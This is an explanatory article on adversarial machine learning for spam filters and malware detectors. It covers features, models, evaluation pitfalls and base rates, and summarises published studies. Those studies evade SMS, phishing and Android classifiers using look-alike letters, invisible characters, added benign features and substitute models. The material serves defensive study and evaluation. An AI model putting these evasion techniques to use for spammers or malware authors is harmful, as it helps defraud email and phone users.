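# Adversarial machine learning for spam filters and malware detectors

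## From messages and programs to a yes-or-no decision

A spam filter sorts incoming email into unwanted bulk mail and legitimate mail. A malware detector separates malicious programs (viruses, spyware, ransomware) from benign ones. Both are binary classifiers, which give every item one of two labels. Since about 2000, developers have increasingly built them with machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the sorting rule from a large set of labelled examples. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how such classifiers fail when someone deliberately tampers with their inputs or training data, and how to build classifiers that fail less.

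Spam filters and malware detectors label items in similar ways. Software called a feature extractor turns the email or program into a fixed-length list of numbers, the feature vector. Some entries in the vector are binary features, which are 1 if a property is present and 0 if not. Others are real-valued features, which record a measured quantity such as file size. A trained model turns the vector into one number, the score, and the item counts as malicious if the score is above a threshold the operator has chosen. By convention, the malicious class is the positive class and the benign class is the negative one.

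### An email

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) described an early and well-documented spam filter in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. They assembled a public test collection, Ling-Spam, from 2,412 messages on a moderated mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of them had received. In its fullest configuration, their software reduces each word to its base form and discards the 100 most frequent English words. It then keeps between 50 and 700 words, choosing those whose presence or absence carries the most information about whether a message is spam. Each email becomes a row of ones and zeros showing which of these words it contains. Researchers call this kind of representation, which ignores word order, a bag of words.

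Every entry in that vector is binary, but a filter can also use real-valued features, such as the share of capital letters in a message. For spam accounts on social networks, *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) lists the length of the username and the ratio of followers to accounts followed.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues computed the score with naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together:

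odds of spam = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The prior odds are the ratio of spam to legitimate mail in the training data, and each r is the probability of seeing that entry (word present, or word absent) in spam, divided by its probability in legitimate mail. For example, an email might contain "free" and "remove" but not "university". The prior odds in Ling-Spam are about 1 to 5, or 0.2; the word frequencies here are invented. If "free" occurs in 40% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, its presence multiplies the odds by 8. If "remove" occurs in 30% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, its presence multiplies them by 15. If "university" is missing from 95% of spam and 60% of legitimate mail, its absence multiplies them by about 1.6. The final odds are roughly 38 to 1, a 97% probability of spam. If the sender adds "university", the last factor becomes 5% over 40%, or one eighth, and the odds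 fall to 3 to 1, a 75% probability. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, which is false of real language, but it often works well anyway.

The verdict still depends on the threshold, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues based on how harmful each kind of error is. If blocking one legitimate message is as bad as letting λ spam messages through, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed λ. They tried λ = 1, 9 and 999, which correspond to probability thresholds of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999. At 0.5 the filter blocks both versions of the invented email. At 0.9 it blocks the original and passes the version with the extra word, and at 0.999 it passes both.

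### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A two-class decision has four possible outcomes. The table shows the count of each for the Ling-Spam filter with 100 words and λ = 1. The counts follow from the percentages that Androutsopoulos and colleagues published.

| | Flagged as spam | Passed as legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 398 (true positives) | 83 (false negatives) | 481 |
| Legitimate | 2 (false positives) | 2,410 (true negatives) | 2,412 |

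The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, here 398 of 481, or 83%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags, here 2 of 2,412, or 0.08%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 398 of 400. TPR and FPR each describe a single class, whereas precision also depends on how common spam is in the mail stream.

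Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The detector's operating point is the threshold in use together with the resulting TPR and FPR. At λ = 999, the best version of the filter, which used a list of exactly 300 words, blocked no legitimate mail but caught only 63% of the spam. With every other list length the researchers tried, the filter did worse by their cost measure than no filter at all, because a single blocked legitimate message was enough to cancel the benefit. They concluded that the filter was not safe to use where blocked mail is deleted.

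### An Android app

Malware detectors of this kind mostly rely on static analysis, examining a program without running it. For Android, the most widely reused feature set comes from *Drebin* (2014), in which Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues built a detector light enough to run on a phone. The detector extracts eight sets of text strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, a file in which every app must declare the hardware it requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system events it listens for. The other four come from the code: calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that are common in malware, and network addresses. Each distinct string is one binary feature.

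The original collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps yields 545,333 distinct strings, and the average app has 48 of them, according to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018). An app's vector is therefore almost entirely zeros.

Arp and colleagues score an app with a linear model, which adds up fixed weights for the features present and labels the app malware if the total exceeds a threshold. They train it as a support vector machine, which picks the weights that leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, the five features with the highest weights are a call to send a text message (1.12), the permission to send one (0.84), the telephony hardware (0.57), a second messaging call (0.52) and the permission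 to read the phone's state (0.50). Together they add 3.55 to the score. Features typical of benign apps can have negative weights, which lower the total. The detector caught 94% of the malicious apps at a false positive rate of 1%. Naive Bayes on binary features is also a linear model, since taking logarithms turns its product of probabilities into a sum.

Most of the half-million features contribute very little. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues rebuilt the detector on four collections of apps in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* (2021), and the number of features ranged from 389,957 to 1,486,191. Between 89% and 94% of them were component names and network addresses, which are strings that an app's developer chooses freely. About a thousandth of the features performed about as well as the full set.

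Later researchers therefore usually cut the list to about 10,000 strings, though they do not all keep the same ones. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace the number to SEC-SVM, a later linear detector whose designers ranked strings by the difference between their frequency in malware and in benign apps. Others keep the strings with the largest weights in a linear model, and *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) keeps the most frequent ones. Two papers that report results on "10,000 Drebin features" may thus be using different strings. Strings outside the list have no effect on the score, and in a collection of Google Play apps that Herzog and colleagues used, a list of 10,000 covered a median of only 28% of an app's strings.

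### A Windows program

The standard public benchmark for Windows malware detection is *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), compiled from 1.1 million files in the portable executable (PE) format. Anderson and Roth published features instead of the files themselves, partly because copyright often forbids sharing benign software.

Their paper prints the record of one unlabelled file, which contains both kinds of feature. The yes-or-no entries include relocation data (1), a debug section (0) and a digital signature (0). The measured quantities include a size of 33,334 bytes, 41 imported functions, 170 readable strings and an entropy of 6.37 for the section that holds the code. Entropy here measures how unpredictable the bytes are on a scale from 0 to 8, and compressed or encrypted content comes close to 8. Another 256 entries give each possible byte value's share of the file.

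Names need different handling because nobody can list every function that a program might import. EMBER uses the hashing trick, in which a formula assigns each name to one of a fixed number of slots, 1,024 for functions and 256 for the libraries that contain them. These entries begin as yes-or-no properties, but two names can land in the same slot, so an entry does not always stand for one function. The first version of the vector had 2,351 entries, and the second, from 2018, has 2,381 in nine groups. *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) explains that the added group describes the data directories, which are pointers to tables inside the file.

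Anderson and Roth turned the vector into a score with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of tests on single features, such as whether the file is larger than some size and then whether it has a signature. Each chain ends in a leaf that holds a number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees. Because each test compares a feature with a cut-off, a small change to a real-valued feature doesn't affect the score unless the feature crosses a cut-off, and then the score jumps. A feature's effect also depends on the tests that came before it. With the threshold at 0.871, the ensemble caught about 93% of malicious files at an FPR below 0.1%. Allowing an FPR of up to 1% raised the TPR to 98%.

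A neural network combines features through layers of weighted sums. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained such networks on Drebin features in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. Each unit in their networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer does the same with those outputs, and the last one produces two probabilities, benign and malicious, that sum to 1. Stacking layers lets the network represent combinations of features that a single sum cannot. But Herzog and colleagues point out that the first layer still adds up a set of weights for each feature present, as a linear model does, so enough benign features can outweigh the malicious ones. Other networks, such as MalConv, need no extractor because they take the raw bytes of a file. Anderson and Roth trained MalConv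 on the files behind EMBER. It caught slightly fewer malicious files than the trees at the same limits on FPR, despite having about a hundred times as many adjustable parameters.

EMBER had become outdated by 2025, when Joyce, Zak and colleagues released its successor, *EMBER2024*. It covers 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024, and it adds Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents to the Windows files. The feature vector grows to 2,568 entries. New entries describe the certificates in a file's digital signature, the presence of 76 suggestive strings or patterns, and 88 kinds of warning or error that software raises when parsing a malformed file. Only the first 696 entries apply to non-Windows files.

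The more important addition is a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged later. The original EMBER had counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 products flagged it, and Anderson and Roth described the resulting dataset as relatively easy. An untuned tree ensemble caught 94.5% of the malware in EMBER2024's ordinary test set at an FPR of 1%. The chance that it scored a random malicious file above a random benign one was over 99% on the ordinary test set but about 95% on the challenge set, so it misranked pairs several times as often.

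### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An attacker can interfere with a learned detector before or after training. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns, for instance by getting misleading examples into the mail a filter learns from. In evasion, the attacker alters a malicious item at test time so that the trained detector labels it benign, as the spammer did above by adding "university". Herzog and colleagues describe the usual setting, in which the attacker controls the program but can't change the feature extractor or the trained model. The altered program must also still work, which limits how much of the feature vector the attacker can change.

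Attackers also differ in what they know, and the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies evasion on this basis. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which changes would lower the score most. A black-box attacker can only submit items and observe the result. As Grosse and colleagues describe, black-box attackers can narrow this gap by collecting the target's outputs for many queries, training a substitute model on them, and using the substitute to find changes that often fool the original as well. Researchers also study grey-box attackers, who know part of the system, such as the list of features but not the weights. White-box tests are the most demanding, and a detector's developers can always run them because they have the model.

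## Why spam and malware are used to study evasion

Most machine learning methods assume that the items a classifier receives in use will resemble its training examples. Spammers and malware authors undermine that assumption by changing what they send once a classifier starts to block it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) defines this problem formally, using a model with two players. The classifier learns a rule, C, from training data. The adversary, who takes C into account, can replace each malicious item x with an altered version, A(x), that it hopes C will label benign. Benign items stay the same. A classification task is adversarial when the data change in this way as a function of the classifier.

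Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, which researchers call concept drift. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, counted words in an archive of spam from 2002. Words such as "nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in a single week, along with a bank-transfer fraud, and "christmas" surged late in the year. These changes would have happened regardless of the filter, and retraining on recent mail is a reasonable remedy. But spammers started writing "v.ia.g.ra" because filters checked for "viagra", and once a filter detects the new spelling, they have a reason to invent another. As Dalvi and colleagues point out, learning methods designed for concept drift allow data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. A real mail stream contains both kinds of change, so a falling detection rate does not prove that anyone is evading the filter.

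Evading a spam filter or malware detector also differs from the standard attack on an image classifier, in which the attacker usually adjusts pixels so slightly that a person sees the same picture. A spam email or malicious program can look quite different after the change, as long as it still serves its purpose. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker could make it. Adding a large block of unused code may not affect what a program does, but one wrong byte can stop it from running. Phishing pages, which imitate a bank or other trusted site to steal passwords, are an intermediate case because they have to keep looking like the original.

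### The case for these two tasks

Many other tasks have adaptive opponents, and Dalvi and colleagues list fraud detection, network intrusion detection and web search among them. Fawcett recommended spam mainly because anyone can collect it, whereas companies do not release their customers' transactions and he knew of no public dataset of genuine fraud. He admitted that he wanted researchers to study spam for the good of their own field, and doubted that spam filtering would gain much from it.

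The argument for using spam and malware to study evasion depends on five conditions: the opponent is real and has a motive, altering a message or program has some downside for the opponent, the label is still correct after the alteration, data is plentiful, and the opponent can learn from feedback what works. Spam filtering and malware detection meet some of these conditions better than others.

There is strong evidence that spam filters and malware detectors face real opponents. Spammers want people to read their email, and filters block their messages. Fawcett describes how spammers and filters adapted to each other. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which email programs soon began to discard. When filters began to scan message text too, spammers broke up telltale words with punctuation and with formatting code that is invisible on screen. Some filters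 then removed these additions before scanning and treated them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded messages with ordinary English words to mislead filters that rely on word statistics. Malware authors have a similar motive to evade detection, since a program that sends premium-rate text messages earns nothing if the phone blocks it.

The condition about cost makes evasion worth studying. Without it, a spammer could evade any filter by sending an ordinary email that sells nothing. Dalvi and colleagues assign a cost to changing each feature and a gain to each malicious item that gets through, and their adversary alters an item only if the total cost is below the gain. Real costs are harder to determine. The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs exactly, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice. Some alterations, such as inserting a space in a word,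 may also have almost no cost.

Spam and malware usually keep their original labels when they are altered. A misspelled advertisement is still an advertisement, so a researcher doesn't need anyone to judge the new version. With malware, the researcher can run the altered file to check that it still does harm. Spam also has to convince its recipient, so a message that evades the filter but that nobody believes is only a partial success. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, note that a string of unrelated words may get past the filter and still make the reader suspicious.

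A more serious problem is that the original label may be wrong. Malware researchers often label files by counting how many antivirus products flag them. A high cut-off, like EMBER's, leaves out files that only some products flag, and these may well include the best-disguised malware. Even a low cut-off would have labelled every file in EMBER2024's challenge set benign at its first scan. Counting verdicts is also a poor way to check whether an altered file is still malicious. If the products no longer flag it, the alteration may have made it harmless or may have helped it evade them.

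### Limits of the available data

Spam is as plentiful as Fawcett claimed. A researcher can create email addresses, advertise them online and wait. Legitimate mail is much harder to obtain because it contains personal details, and working around this problem distorts the data. One early collection, "spambase", contains only word frequencies to protect its contributors' privacy, so other researchers cannot test different features or see what an altered message would look like. Ling-Spam takes its legitimate mail from a linguists' mailing list, so a filter trained on it may partly learn to recognise messages about linguistics rather than legitimate mail in general. Large spam archives have a different bias, according to Fawcett, because the people who keep them often run whole websites and sometimes plant addresses to attract spam.

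Researchers still use the old collections. Tang and Li used the Enron set of about 33,000 emails, Ling-Spam, and a set of 5,572 text messages to test filters based on language models. About half of the Enron emails are spam, compared with 17% of their copy of Ling-Spam and 13% of the text messages. These proportions reflect how people assembled the collections, not how common spam is in actual inboxes.

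Malware researchers also have trouble sharing benign files, which is partly why EMBER contains feature vectors instead of the files themselves. Vectors are enough to train a detector and measure its errors, but they are not enough to fully study evasion. A researcher can change a number in a vector but, without the program, cannot make the same change there and check that it would still run.

Stored data also cannot show how spammers would respond to a new filter. The spammers whose messages are in Ling-Spam were responding, if at all, to the filters of about 2000. Fawcett adds that the standard collections of his day lacked reliable dates, so they could not show how spam changed over time. To test a new filter, researchers therefore have to act as the opponent themselves, and the value of the experiment depends on how realistically they do so.

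### What attackers can find out

An attacker who sees which messages get through can adjust the next batch, and Tang and Li describe spammers who refine their wording this way. How much an attacker learns depends largely on where the filter runs. If it runs on a company's server, outsiders have at most black-box access, which the company can restrict. If it runs on the user's phone or computer, as Drebin can, the attacker can obtain a copy and study how it works.

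The text message filters that Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* show how feedback can be limited. Two of the online services return only a whole-number score, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 6, and the services restrict how many requests a user can make. These limits prevented the researchers from measuring the services at many thresholds. They would also slow an attacker looking for small improvements in the score.

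### Do deployed filters fail as laboratory models do?

Deployed spam filters use more information than laboratory filters, which usually examine only a message's content. Salman and colleagues explain that mobile operators check where a text message came from, whether the sender's identity is forged and how many similar messages are arriving. Phone apps can also check lists of suspicious numbers and links. Changing a message's wording does not affect most of these checks, so an attack that defeats a laboratory model might still fail against a deployed system.

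Salman and colleagues tested the part of the system that classifies messages by their content. They studied three phone apps (Mezo, SMS Shield and VeroSMS), three online services, and models that anyone can download. They drew a test set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages from a collection of about 67,000 texts dating from 2012 to 2024. To test the apps, they sent texts from a newly registered SIM card and recorded by hand whether each app flagged them. The new card had no history, so no blacklist or reputation score could influence the result.

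The filters made many mistakes even on unaltered messages. Mezo missed 8% of spam, VeroSMS 24% and SMS Shield 27%. The online services, none of which was built specifically for text messages, did worse. SpamHunter missed 85% of spam and OOPSpam 69%. Plino missed only 17%, but it flagged 65% of legitimate messages. The researchers downloaded 33 open models and could run 11 of them. The seven most accurate missed between 9% and 32% of spam.

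The researchers then set aside 300 spam messages to alter. Six kinds of alteration were visible, such as adding a space or swapping two letters in a common spam word, and left links and phone numbers intact. Of the two invisible kinds, one added characters that do not appear on screen and the other replaced letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. The table shows the three alterations that reduced the apps' performance most.

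| App | Spam missed, unaltered | Space added | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 10% | 53% | 57% | 59% |
| SMS Shield | 22% | 49% | 55% | 57% |
| VeroSMS | 21% | 45% | 54% | 60% |

The other visible alterations raised the miss rate to between 28% and 42%. Mezo was the best app on ordinary spam, but it had no advantage on spam with look-alike letters. The miss rates in the first column differ slightly from those on the main test set, probably because the altered messages came from a smaller sample.

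Salman and colleagues also trained their own models, which allow a rough comparison with the apps. Their best model, based on the language model BERT, still caught at least 94% of spam after every visible alteration but only 41% after the switch to look-alike letters, almost the same as the apps. Their three bag-of-words models caught less than 20% after any alteration. The apps handled visible alterations worse than the best laboratory model but better than the weakest.

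The figures for the open models are less reliable. One model caught 68% of spam in the main test but 99.7% of unaltered spam in the alteration test, too large a gap for a smaller sample to explain. Another caught more spam after each visible alteration than before. The results for the apps are more consistent, although they come from one SIM card in one country. They also cover only content filters. A spammer sending thousands of these messages would still have to get past the operator's checks, so the table does not show how much altered spam reaches people.

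An experiment by Salman and colleagues shows why tests outside the laboratory matter. Before relying on the invisible alterations, they sent ten messages of each type to an Android phone and an iPhone. The invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact. A third method, which uses control characters to reverse the displayed order of text, did not, even though it had fooled many of the models offline.

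### Chrome's phishing filter

An earlier study, *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016), examined a filter with more than a billion users, the classifier that Google's Chrome browser used to recognise phishing pages. Chrome first compared a page's address with a blacklist. If the address was not listed, a classifier inside the browser gave the page a score between 0 and 1, based on its address, structure and wording. The classifier's features were either yes-or-no properties or quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the score reached 0.5, Chrome asked Google's servers to check the page and blocked it only if they confirmed that it was phishing.

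Because Chrome's phishing classifier ran on the user's own machine, Liang and colleagues could fully recover 85% of its 2,130 scoring rules, even though Google had disguised the feature names. They then collected 100 recent phishing pages and got all of them past the filter by adding features typical of legitimate pages. In a separate test, removing suspicious features also worked for all 100. When they added only structural features, they needed 2.2 per page on average. Adding six phrases to a fake bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Google's servers ran a more thorough check, but it gave no protection because Chrome requested it only for pages with high scores. Google's developers had expected evasion of their server-side classifier to be limited or difficult, since an altered page would have to remain both useful and convincing, but Liang and colleagues found that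 evading the browser's classifier took little effort.

Google later added a neural network that examines a shrunken screenshot of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) slightly altered the appearance of 135 real phishing pages that the network had detected, and all 135 then evaded detection. With two simple defences, the network detected most of the altered pages again. The technique from 2016 still worked against the older classifier.

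A filter that researchers can evade every time may still stop many attacks, presumably because most phishers do not tailor their pages to get past it. Chrome's phishing protection as a whole produced over 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022, according to Miao and colleagues.

### How real attackers behave

Much of the research on evasion assumes a more methodical attacker. Many published attacks use the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes as each feature changes. The attacker can use the gradient to find the changes that will lower the score fastest, but needs the model or a good substitute to calculate it.

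*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) concludes that actual attackers rely on simple tactics rather than computing gradients. Its evidence includes 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors. The paper grew out of a research seminar that opened with a survey of machine learning practitioners, whose reaction to securing their models was summed up in the question "Why do so?" Its authors include researchers from universities, Meta and the antivirus company Norton.

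Researchers who study network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in internet traffic, have also raised this objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients. Outsiders cannot see these models or query them freely, and the features depend on one another, so an intruder cannot change them at will. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says that earlier reviews ignored how modern models change over time, which matters because an alteration tuned to one version of a model may fail against the next.

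These arguments apply less well to filters that attackers can copy. Both Chrome studies extracted a working model from the browser, and Miao and colleagues rebuilt theirs to calculate gradients. The method is therefore possible outside the laboratory, though here it was still researchers who used it. The lack of known criminal cases is also limited evidence that criminals don't use it, because one cannot tell from an altered file how its author chose the changes.

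Another reply is that an attacker can get similar results without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests an attack that uses gradients to find promising changes and then tries many of them. It suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow the same procedure but pick the changes at random. This is an assumption about attackers, and the random version would probably need more attempts, which matters where the filter's owner limits queries. The distinction almost disappears with simple models. In a linear model, a feature's weight is its gradient, so an attacker who looks for the features with the most favourable weights is already using the same information.

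Simple attacks vary widely in how much harm they do. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested easy, realistic alterations on phishing detectors and found that performance fell by 3% to 10%, while some detectors were immune to the most realistic attacks. Salman and colleagues used no gradients from the apps they tested, yet a single type of alteration more than doubled each app's miss rate. Evasion is therefore a practical problem whether or not attackers use gradients. Gradient attacks can show how badly a detector can fail against a well-informed opponent, but their success rates are not estimates of how often criminals get through. Developers also need to test the crude changes that attackers are known to make, since a defence designed around gradients may not stop a change as simple as an added space.

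## What changes when spam or malware is rare

Salman and colleagues tested spam filters on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, but a live stream is rarely so balanced. Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. The prevalence, also called the base rate, is 0.1%. The company's detector has a TPR of 95%, so it catches 950 malicious files and misses 50. If its FPR is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign files. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms are correct, so its precision is 8.7%.

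A stricter threshold helps. If the FPR drops to 0.1%, the detector raises 999 false alarms and precision rises to 48.7%. (A real detector would also catch less malware at the stricter threshold. The example keeps the TPR at 95% to show the effect of false alarms alone.)

### Precision and the base rate

The same calculation works for a stream of any size. If there are N items and the prevalence is π, then πN items are malicious and the detector flags TPR·πN of them. The other (1 − π)N items are benign, and it flags FPR·(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives the precision:

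precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

It is often easier to think in odds, as in the naive Bayes filter:

correct alarms : false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × (π / (1 − π))

At an FPR of 0.1%, an alarm multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 950. The odds start at 1 to 999, so an alarm raises them to 950 to 999, slightly worse than even. For a precision of 90%, the company would need an FPR of about 0.01%, or roughly 106 false alarms in a million files.

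The table shows the precision of a detector with a TPR of 95% at different levels of prevalence.

| Malicious share of the stream | Precision at FPR 1% | Precision at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 48.7% |

The detector separates the classes equally well in every row. Salman and colleagues trained an SMS model whose precision falls less sharply, from 99.18% on balanced data to 86.36% when 5% of messages are spam.

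People tend to overlook prevalence when they judge what an alarm means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

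Axelsson then applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The prevalence is therefore 0.002%. Even if the software detects every trace, its FPR must be 0.001% for 66% of its alarms to be correct. At an FPR of 0.1%, only about 2% are correct. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% has less effect. With an FPR of 0.001%, it reduces the share of correct alarms from 66% to 58%. He concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software more than missed attacks do.

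Axelsson's argument also depends on how people respond to alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. By that standard, the example detector is barely usable even at an FPR of 0.1%.

One remedy is to check flagged items again. At an FPR of 1%, 8.7% of the files that the example detector flags are malicious, so a second check starts from a much higher prevalence than the first. If the second check also has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, then about 90% of the files that both checks flag are malicious. However, an attacker only has to get past one of the two checks, as happened with Chrome's phishing filter.

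### The class ratio in training, in testing and in use

Researchers use the word "imbalance" for the training data, the test data and the live stream, but the class ratio has a different role in each. Developers can choose any training ratio that produces a good detector, but they can only estimate the live ratio. If the results include precision, the test ratio should match the live one, because precision depends on the class ratio.

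The live ratio is hard to estimate. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) gathered four estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious: about 6% from a large company, shared privately; about 8% from a study of app markets; 6% to 10% from a Google security report; and 18.8% from AndroZoo, a research archive of millions of apps. They settled on 10%. Malware is not rare everywhere, and they cite research in which most software downloads were malicious.

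The share of spam changes from person to person and from day to day. Fawcett cites a month of one person's mail in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Spam and legitimate mail come from unrelated senders, so their volumes rise and fall independently. In 2002 the amount of spam surged worldwide after many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia. Fawcett concluded that no fixed ratio of spam to legitimate mail would be correct.

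| Data | Malicious share |
|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 16.6% |
| Spam collections used in research, around 2000 | 16.6% to 88.2% |
| One person's mail, by day | 32% to 90% |
| Android apps, four estimates | 6% to 18.8% |
| Hypercube, the Google Play apps used by Herzog and colleagues | 9.5% to 10.8% |
| EMBER, labelled files | 50% |
| Main SMS test set of Salman and colleagues | 50% |
| Log records in Axelsson's example | 0.002% |

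Most of the Android percentages are shares of distinct apps, not of installations. A popular benign app may be on millions of phones while a malicious one is on a few hundred, so the share of installations that are malicious could be far below 10%. The 0.1% prevalence in the company example is invented, and if prevalence were 10%, an FPR of 1% would be much less of a problem. Because precision depends on prevalence, a reported precision is hard to interpret unless the report says which stream it refers to.

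### How unrealistic test data inflates results

Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much the class ratio matters. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malicious, and rebuilt two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, the second of which examines which functions in an app call which others. They varied the share of malware in the training and test sets, mostly by removing benign apps. They also compared a split with mixed dates, where the training set could include apps newer than those in the test set, with a split in date order, where the detectors trained on apps from 2014 and classified apps from 2015 and 2016.

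Their results are F1 scores. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

| Malware in training / in test | Drebin, mixed dates | Drebin, dates in order | MaMaDroid, mixed dates | MaMaDroid, dates in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
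| 90% / 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The realistic scores, from the first row with dates in order, are 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. The MaMaDroid paper had reported scores of up to 0.99, the highest on data that was 86% malware.

The inflation is clearest in the second and fourth rows. When the training apps are older than the test apps, a Drebin detector trained on 90% malware has an F1 of 0.45 if 10% of the test apps are malicious and 0.94 if 90% are. Recall does not change, because the detector and the malware in the test are the same. But there are fewer benign apps to flag by mistake, so precision rises, which raises F1.

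The test ratio makes little difference to detectors trained on 10% malware. Drebin's score rises only from 0.58 to 0.62, presumably because this version raises few false alarms and loses most of its points by missing new malware. For these detectors, mixing the dates inflates the score much more than changing the ratio does. An unrealistic ratio therefore inflates a detector's score more when the detector raises many false alarms.

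Unrealistic tests can also rank detectors wrongly. In the best published scores, MaMaDroid beat both Drebin and a neural network that uses Drebin's features. When tests used a realistic ratio of malware to benign apps but still mixed dates across the training and test data, Drebin and the network scored about the same and MaMaDroid scored lower. When the training apps also predated the test apps, the network did best over the two years, with an average monthly F1 of about 0.64, although Drebin led for the first few months.

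A spam filter built by Sahami and colleagues in 1998 had earlier shown a similar drop. Androutsopoulos and colleagues report that it achieved 100% precision and 98.3% recall on test mail that was 88.2% spam, but 92.3% precision and 80.0% recall on a collection with about 20% spam. Recall does not depend on the class ratio, so the second collection must also have contained spam that was harder to recognise.

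Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for testing malware detectors: train only on apps older than the test apps, take malicious and benign apps from the same period, and use a realistic ratio of malicious to benign apps in the test set. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of their paper, reports that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even if developers keep retraining them.

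Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe the class ratio as one of several common problems in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten mistakes, including unrepresentative data, unreliable labels and unsuitable performance measures, and found at least three in every paper. This shows that overoptimistic results are common in the field, but not how many of them come from the class ratio.

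Arp and colleagues, who include Pendlebury and two of his co-authors, advise against removing items with uncertain labels from test data. *TESSERACT* may not fully follow this advice, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one to three antivirus products flagged, about 13% of AndroZoo, as too uncertain to label. These apps are probably harder to classify than average, so even the "realistic" scores may be slightly too high.

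### Choosing a threshold when errors have different costs

The threshold should depend on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks do, which is rarely equal and which precision does not measure. The rule used with Ling-Spam flags an item only when the odds that it is malicious exceed λ, where a false alarm does λ times as much harm as a missed attack. If p is the probability that the item is malicious and a missed attack does one unit of harm, the expected harm is p for letting the item through and λ(1 − p) for flagging it. Flagging therefore does less expected harm when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). Dalvi and colleagues apply the same idea in their two-player model, using a matrix that gives a value to each combination of verdict and true class.

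The values of 1, 9 and 999 that Androutsopoulos and colleagues chose for λ represent different ways of handling blocked mail. At 999, the filter deletes it. At 9, the filter returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, perhaps after answering a simple question to prove they are human. A legitimate sender has to do some extra work, but the message is not lost. At 1, the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work.

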